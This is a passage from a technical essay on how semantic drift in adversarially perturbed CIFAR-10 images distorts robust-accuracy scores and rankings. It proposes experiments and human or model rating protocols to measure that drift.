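Suppose two models each classify 70 of 100 images correctly. If 15 of the first model's failures and 5 of the second's are invalid, excluding them changes the scores to 70/85 = 82.4% and 70/95 = 73.7%. Some of this gap may be justified, because the first model faced more images that were impossible to classify correctly. But the models now have different test sets, and the photographs that are easiest to make unrecognisable are probably among the hardest to classify, so dropping more of them gives the first model an easier test.

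An invalid image also does not prove that the model was right about that photograph. An attack that turns a horse into a dog passes through images that people still call a horse, and the model may already misclassify one of those. AutoAttack's final image does not show whether this happened. A simple check would be to shrink the perturbation until just before the model's prediction returns to "horse", and ask people what they see in that image.

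Removing the same list of images for every model gives them all the same test, but it favours the model that was attacked to produce the list. All 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues called invalid were failures of their own best model, and removing them raised its score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Suppose another model also classifies 7,371 images correctly, but 300 of those are on the list. Without those 300, it scores only 7,071/9,273 = 76.25%. A fairer list would come from attacks on several models, with people also judging the altered images that the models classified correctly.

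### Current scores on CIFAR-10

Bunzel named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model because of its 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved against each model, which is 73.10% for MeanSparse. That result comes from a version of PGD that replaces part of the network with a smoother approximation when computing gradients.

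| Model | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 74.97% | No separate figure |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |

MeanSparse adds an operator to the trained 73.71% network, and its apparent gain of 1.57 points over that network disappears under the stronger attack. RobustBench therefore ranks the original network first. Wu and colleagues' model scores 74.97% under AutoAttack, which appears to be the highest score that no stronger attack has lowered, but RobustBench had not ranked the model as of April 2026.

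AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy by several percentage points. It gave one model built on differential equations a robust accuracy of 71.28%, which fell to 64.20% when an evaluator reused adversarial examples made for a related network. Weak attacks make the measured accuracy too high and invalid images make it too low, so a single figure can contain both errors.

The top three AutoAttack scores are within 1.6 points of each other. Each has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the random sampling of 10,000 test images, but removing the invalid images raised one of the three by almost six points. The ranking of the top three could therefore depend on how drifted images are treated.

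Clean accuracy avoids this problem because the test photographs are unaltered. Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with standard ones of the same or a similar architecture. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models were 7.59 points less accurate on average. In the ranking for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which allows much shorter perturbations, the average gap was 3.50 points. Drift could explain part of the difference between the two gaps, but so could the weaker attack being easier to learn from. The comparison still gives an upper limit on drift's effect on clean accuracy, because drift cannot account for more than the whole loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

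### An experiment that would isolate drift

A direct test would be to train two networks on images that are equally hard for the classifier but differ in how clearly people see the labelled class. For each training photograph, the attack would produce many altered versions within 8/255, using different starting points and rival classes, and people would label them. For example, the current model might give "horse" a probability of 0.3 on two versions of the same photograph, while nine out of ten people call the first a horse and only five out of ten the second. One network would train on images like the first and the other on images like the second, with the same inherited labels, radius, loss and schedule.

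Matching the probability on one model is not enough, because the two networks will soon differ from that model and from each other. The researchers should also match the ℓ2 length of the perturbations and the loss on several separately trained networks. Otherwise the ambiguous set might simply contain stronger attacks.

People cannot label new images for every batch. A practical version could start both networks from the same partly trained checkpoint, train them briefly on labelled images, then attack the updated networks and collect fresh labels. With 5,000 photographs, two versions of each and ten people per image, each stage needs 100,000 judgments. Reznik and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes with 168 main trials. At that rate, one stage would cost about $2,400 before fees and rejected candidates. Labelling every image from 100 epochs of training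 on all 50,000 photographs would cost about $1.2 million per network.

The number of training runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, as the tests by Gowal and colleagues suggest, about six runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 26 of each kind.

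The researchers should test both sets of networks with AutoAttack and, separately, with a long gradient-free attack. AutoAttack already includes a gradient-free attack, but its combined score doesn't show how that attack did alone. The separate result guards against gradient masking and against drift in the test images, since Addepalli and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks tend to preserve the class. If the networks trained on clear images did better under both attacks, drift in the training images would be the likely cause. If they did better only under AutoAttack, the researchers would need people to label the images it produced before drawing a conclusion.

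Published methods for limiting drift lack the two most important controls.

| Method | Equally strong attacks compared | People named the class in training images | Repeated runs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAT | No | No | None in the main tables | No |
| PART | No | No | Three | Yes |
| SIP-AT | No | No; people judged whether images looked altered | Five | Yes |
| Oracle-aligned training | No | No; the researchers inspected examples | Three for ResNet-18 | Yes, plus separate gradient-free attacks |

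In their Gaussian noise comparison, Dong and colleagues came closest to matching difficulty, but they collected no human labels. Bartoldson and colleagues collected human class labels, but only for test images.

### Metrics and models in place of people

Automatic ratings would make the experiment much cheaper. LPIPS, which oracle-aligned training uses, belongs to a family of metrics that compare an altered image with its original. Fazlija and colleagues checked 15 such metrics against people's ratings of how real an image looked. The best of them, TOPIQ, seldom had a rank correlation above 0.3 with those ratings, and the correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks.

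A metric that matched those ratings perfectly could still miss drift, because it would measure only how noticeable a change is. The higher clean accuracy of oracle-aligned training suggests that distance from the original is useful for building an attack, but distance cannot replace a class label.

CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, seems better suited because it can compare a picture with "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a dog", but it is easy to exploit. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that natural photographs typically reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a short description. Images made by starting from random noise and following CLIP's gradient reached at least 0.6, whether the text was a real description or a meaningless string of letters. A high CLIP score is therefore weak evidence of what people see if the attack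 used CLIP's gradient.

An attack on a different classifier would not have used CLIP's gradient, so CLIP might still help as an independent rater. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP should be harder to exploit, and Reznik and colleagues cite work by Croce, Schlarmann and others among the evidence that adversarial training brings models closer to human vision. But the evaluator would still have to check a robust CLIP metric against human class labels for images altered at 8/255, because a model that resists small perturbations may still label as a horse what people would call a dog.

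Vision-language models can answer the same written questions that people are given. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the instructions they had written for people and asked it to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

| Attack | Method | People's mean rating | GPT-4o's mean rating | Altered images GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
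| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | Colour | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Image generator | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| AdvPP | Image generator | −0.52 | +0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | Image generator | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |

GPT-4o did well on obvious changes and badly on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot. Drift at 8/255 mostly involves such doubtful cases. The older GPT-4 had similar trouble in the CIFAR-10 count, where it chose the inherited label much less often than people did. Current models are much more capable than either, so they may be better raters.

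Rating nearly 3,000 images with GPT-4o cost about $4.90, compared with roughly $293 for a study with people. That saving is large enough to justify trying a split in which a model could handle the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. People would also need to check a random sample of the cases the model called clear, because otherwise they would never see a deceptive image that had fooled it.

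### What to ask human raters

SCOOTER is a protocol for online studies of altered images, and Fazlija and colleagues tested it with 346 participants. Each participant first passes a colour blindness test and a comprehension check. Participants then rate 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". The protocol assigns images at random, so a participant might see only one version of a photograph.

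SCOOTER's statistical test is its most useful part. Studies often conclude that two groups are alike because they found no significant difference, when they may just have had too few participants. SCOOTER starts from the opposite assumption, that the mean ratings of real and altered images differ by more than 0.2 points, and calls an attack imperceptible only if the data rule this out. None of the six attacks passed, and even AdvPP had a gap of about 1.1 points.

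SCOOTER has the same limitation for measuring drift as the bird survey by Redgrave and Czajka, because participants judge whether a picture looks altered, not which class it shows. SCOOTER's definition of an adversarial example requires an unchanged human label, but its rating task does not measure this.

The same statistical test would work with class labels. Researchers could require that the share of people who choose the inherited label fall by no more than two percentage points after an attack. If the true share were 95% for both original and altered images, they would need about 2,000 independent judgments of each set for an 80% chance of confirming that the drop is within this limit. The real number would be higher, because judgments by the same person or of the same picture are not independent.

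Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, designed a task that is closer to what is needed to measure drift. Participants choose a class or answer "cannot tell", which separates ambiguous images from deceptive ones. No participant sees the same photograph at two perturbation strengths, so recognizing a lightly perturbed version cannot help them identify a heavily perturbed one. The task also includes images with random noise of the same ℓ2 norm as each perturbation, to show how much the size of a change alone affects recognition. So far, the task has been used only in a pilot with five people.

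Even a small check with human participants can reveal a badly designed robustness test. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns and asked six people to sort them into ten classes with no time limit. The participants' average accuracy stayed above 93% even with the most opaque pattern, so most classifier errors on these images were probably genuine. The check used only 25 photographs at each strength and one type of pattern, and its results don't extend to the other attacks in the study.

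### Misalignment beyond the ball

Three studies from 2026 measured how far classifiers' judgments differ from people's without restricting the images to a small perturbation ball. Their results indicate some of what robust accuracy leaves out, but none measures semantic drift at a perturbation size of 8/255.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, which it calls the network's perceptual manifold. The researchers started from random noise, raised the probability of a class until it passed 0.9, and repeated this many times. They then measured how many directions the resulting images vary in. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

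$$d = \frac{\left( \sum_j \lambda_j \right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. Three directions with equal variance give $d = 3$, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give $d \approx 1.4$, because one direction has most of the variance. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. The researchers call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

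A set that extends in nearly every direction also passes close to almost any image, which could explain why a small perturbation is enough to reach another class. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose from very low to 3,072. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but even in the most robust networks, the dimension of these sets was still far from that of natural images.

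Drift could distort the robust accuracy in this correlation, because that accuracy is computed with inherited labels. The dimension mostly describes the set of inputs a network accepts far from any photograph. Excess invariance could enlarge that set, but so could a tendency, unrelated to drift, to accept noise, and the measure does not distinguish the two.

Borji looked for images far from the original on which a classifier keeps its correct answer, $f(x') = y$. At an ℓ2 distance of 16, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier still gave the original label to every selected image with almost full confidence. A second network, which the attack had not used, recognised only 48.5% of them. The five people in the pilot also did worse than the attacked classifier. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful.

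These images resemble invariance errors, but the distance is about nine times the longest perturbation that 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The condition $f(x') = y$ also does not depend on the human label, so a much brighter copy of a photograph would satisfy it. The second network is a doubtful substitute for people, because it may fail on images that people can still recognize. Random noise of the same length reduced its accuracy further, to about 15%. The attacked classifier is therefore unusually tolerant of this perturbation, but the perturbation destroys less of the image than noise does.

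Reznik and colleagues asked people directly about the boundary between classes. They generated 1,008 pictures, each targeting two of four robust ImageNet classifiers. Each classifier agreed with the 60 participants about half the time on the pictures that targeted it.

The design forced the average score of the four classifiers to be close to 50%, but any single classifier could score well above or below that. In a simulation, a classifier whose predictions matched human choices scored about 86%, which would have left the other three with an average of about 38%. All four scored near chance, so none clearly matched human choices better than the others.

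The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so unclear pictures do not explain the result. Even when all ten people agreed, the four classifiers matched them on only 45.3% to 54.5% of the pictures.

Part of the failure is specific to the classifier under attack. On pictures made to target other models, the same four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The 17 other robust models averaged 67.3% agreement with people, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Among these 17 models, higher robust accuracy was not reliably associated with better agreement, so a higher robustness ranking does not indicate that a classifier labels pictures more as people do. With so few models, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

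Inherited labels could have contributed to this misalignment by teaching the classifiers to ignore real changes of class. The study cannot test that explanation because all 21 classifiers were adversarially trained, with no standard model for comparison. They also differed in architecture, training data and augmentation, and there was only one trained copy of each. The generator that produced the images had no limit on pixel changes, so most of the images lie in regions where adversarial training does not directly constrain a classifier's predictions. A classifier could disagree with people there even if every training label had been correct.

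To find the cause of the misalignment, researchers could show pictures of this kind to the two sets of networks from the isolating experiment. Those networks would share an architecture, training set and attack strength, and differ only in how clearly people saw the labelled class in the training images. If the networks trained on clear images matched people's judgements more often, drift would be at least part of the cause.
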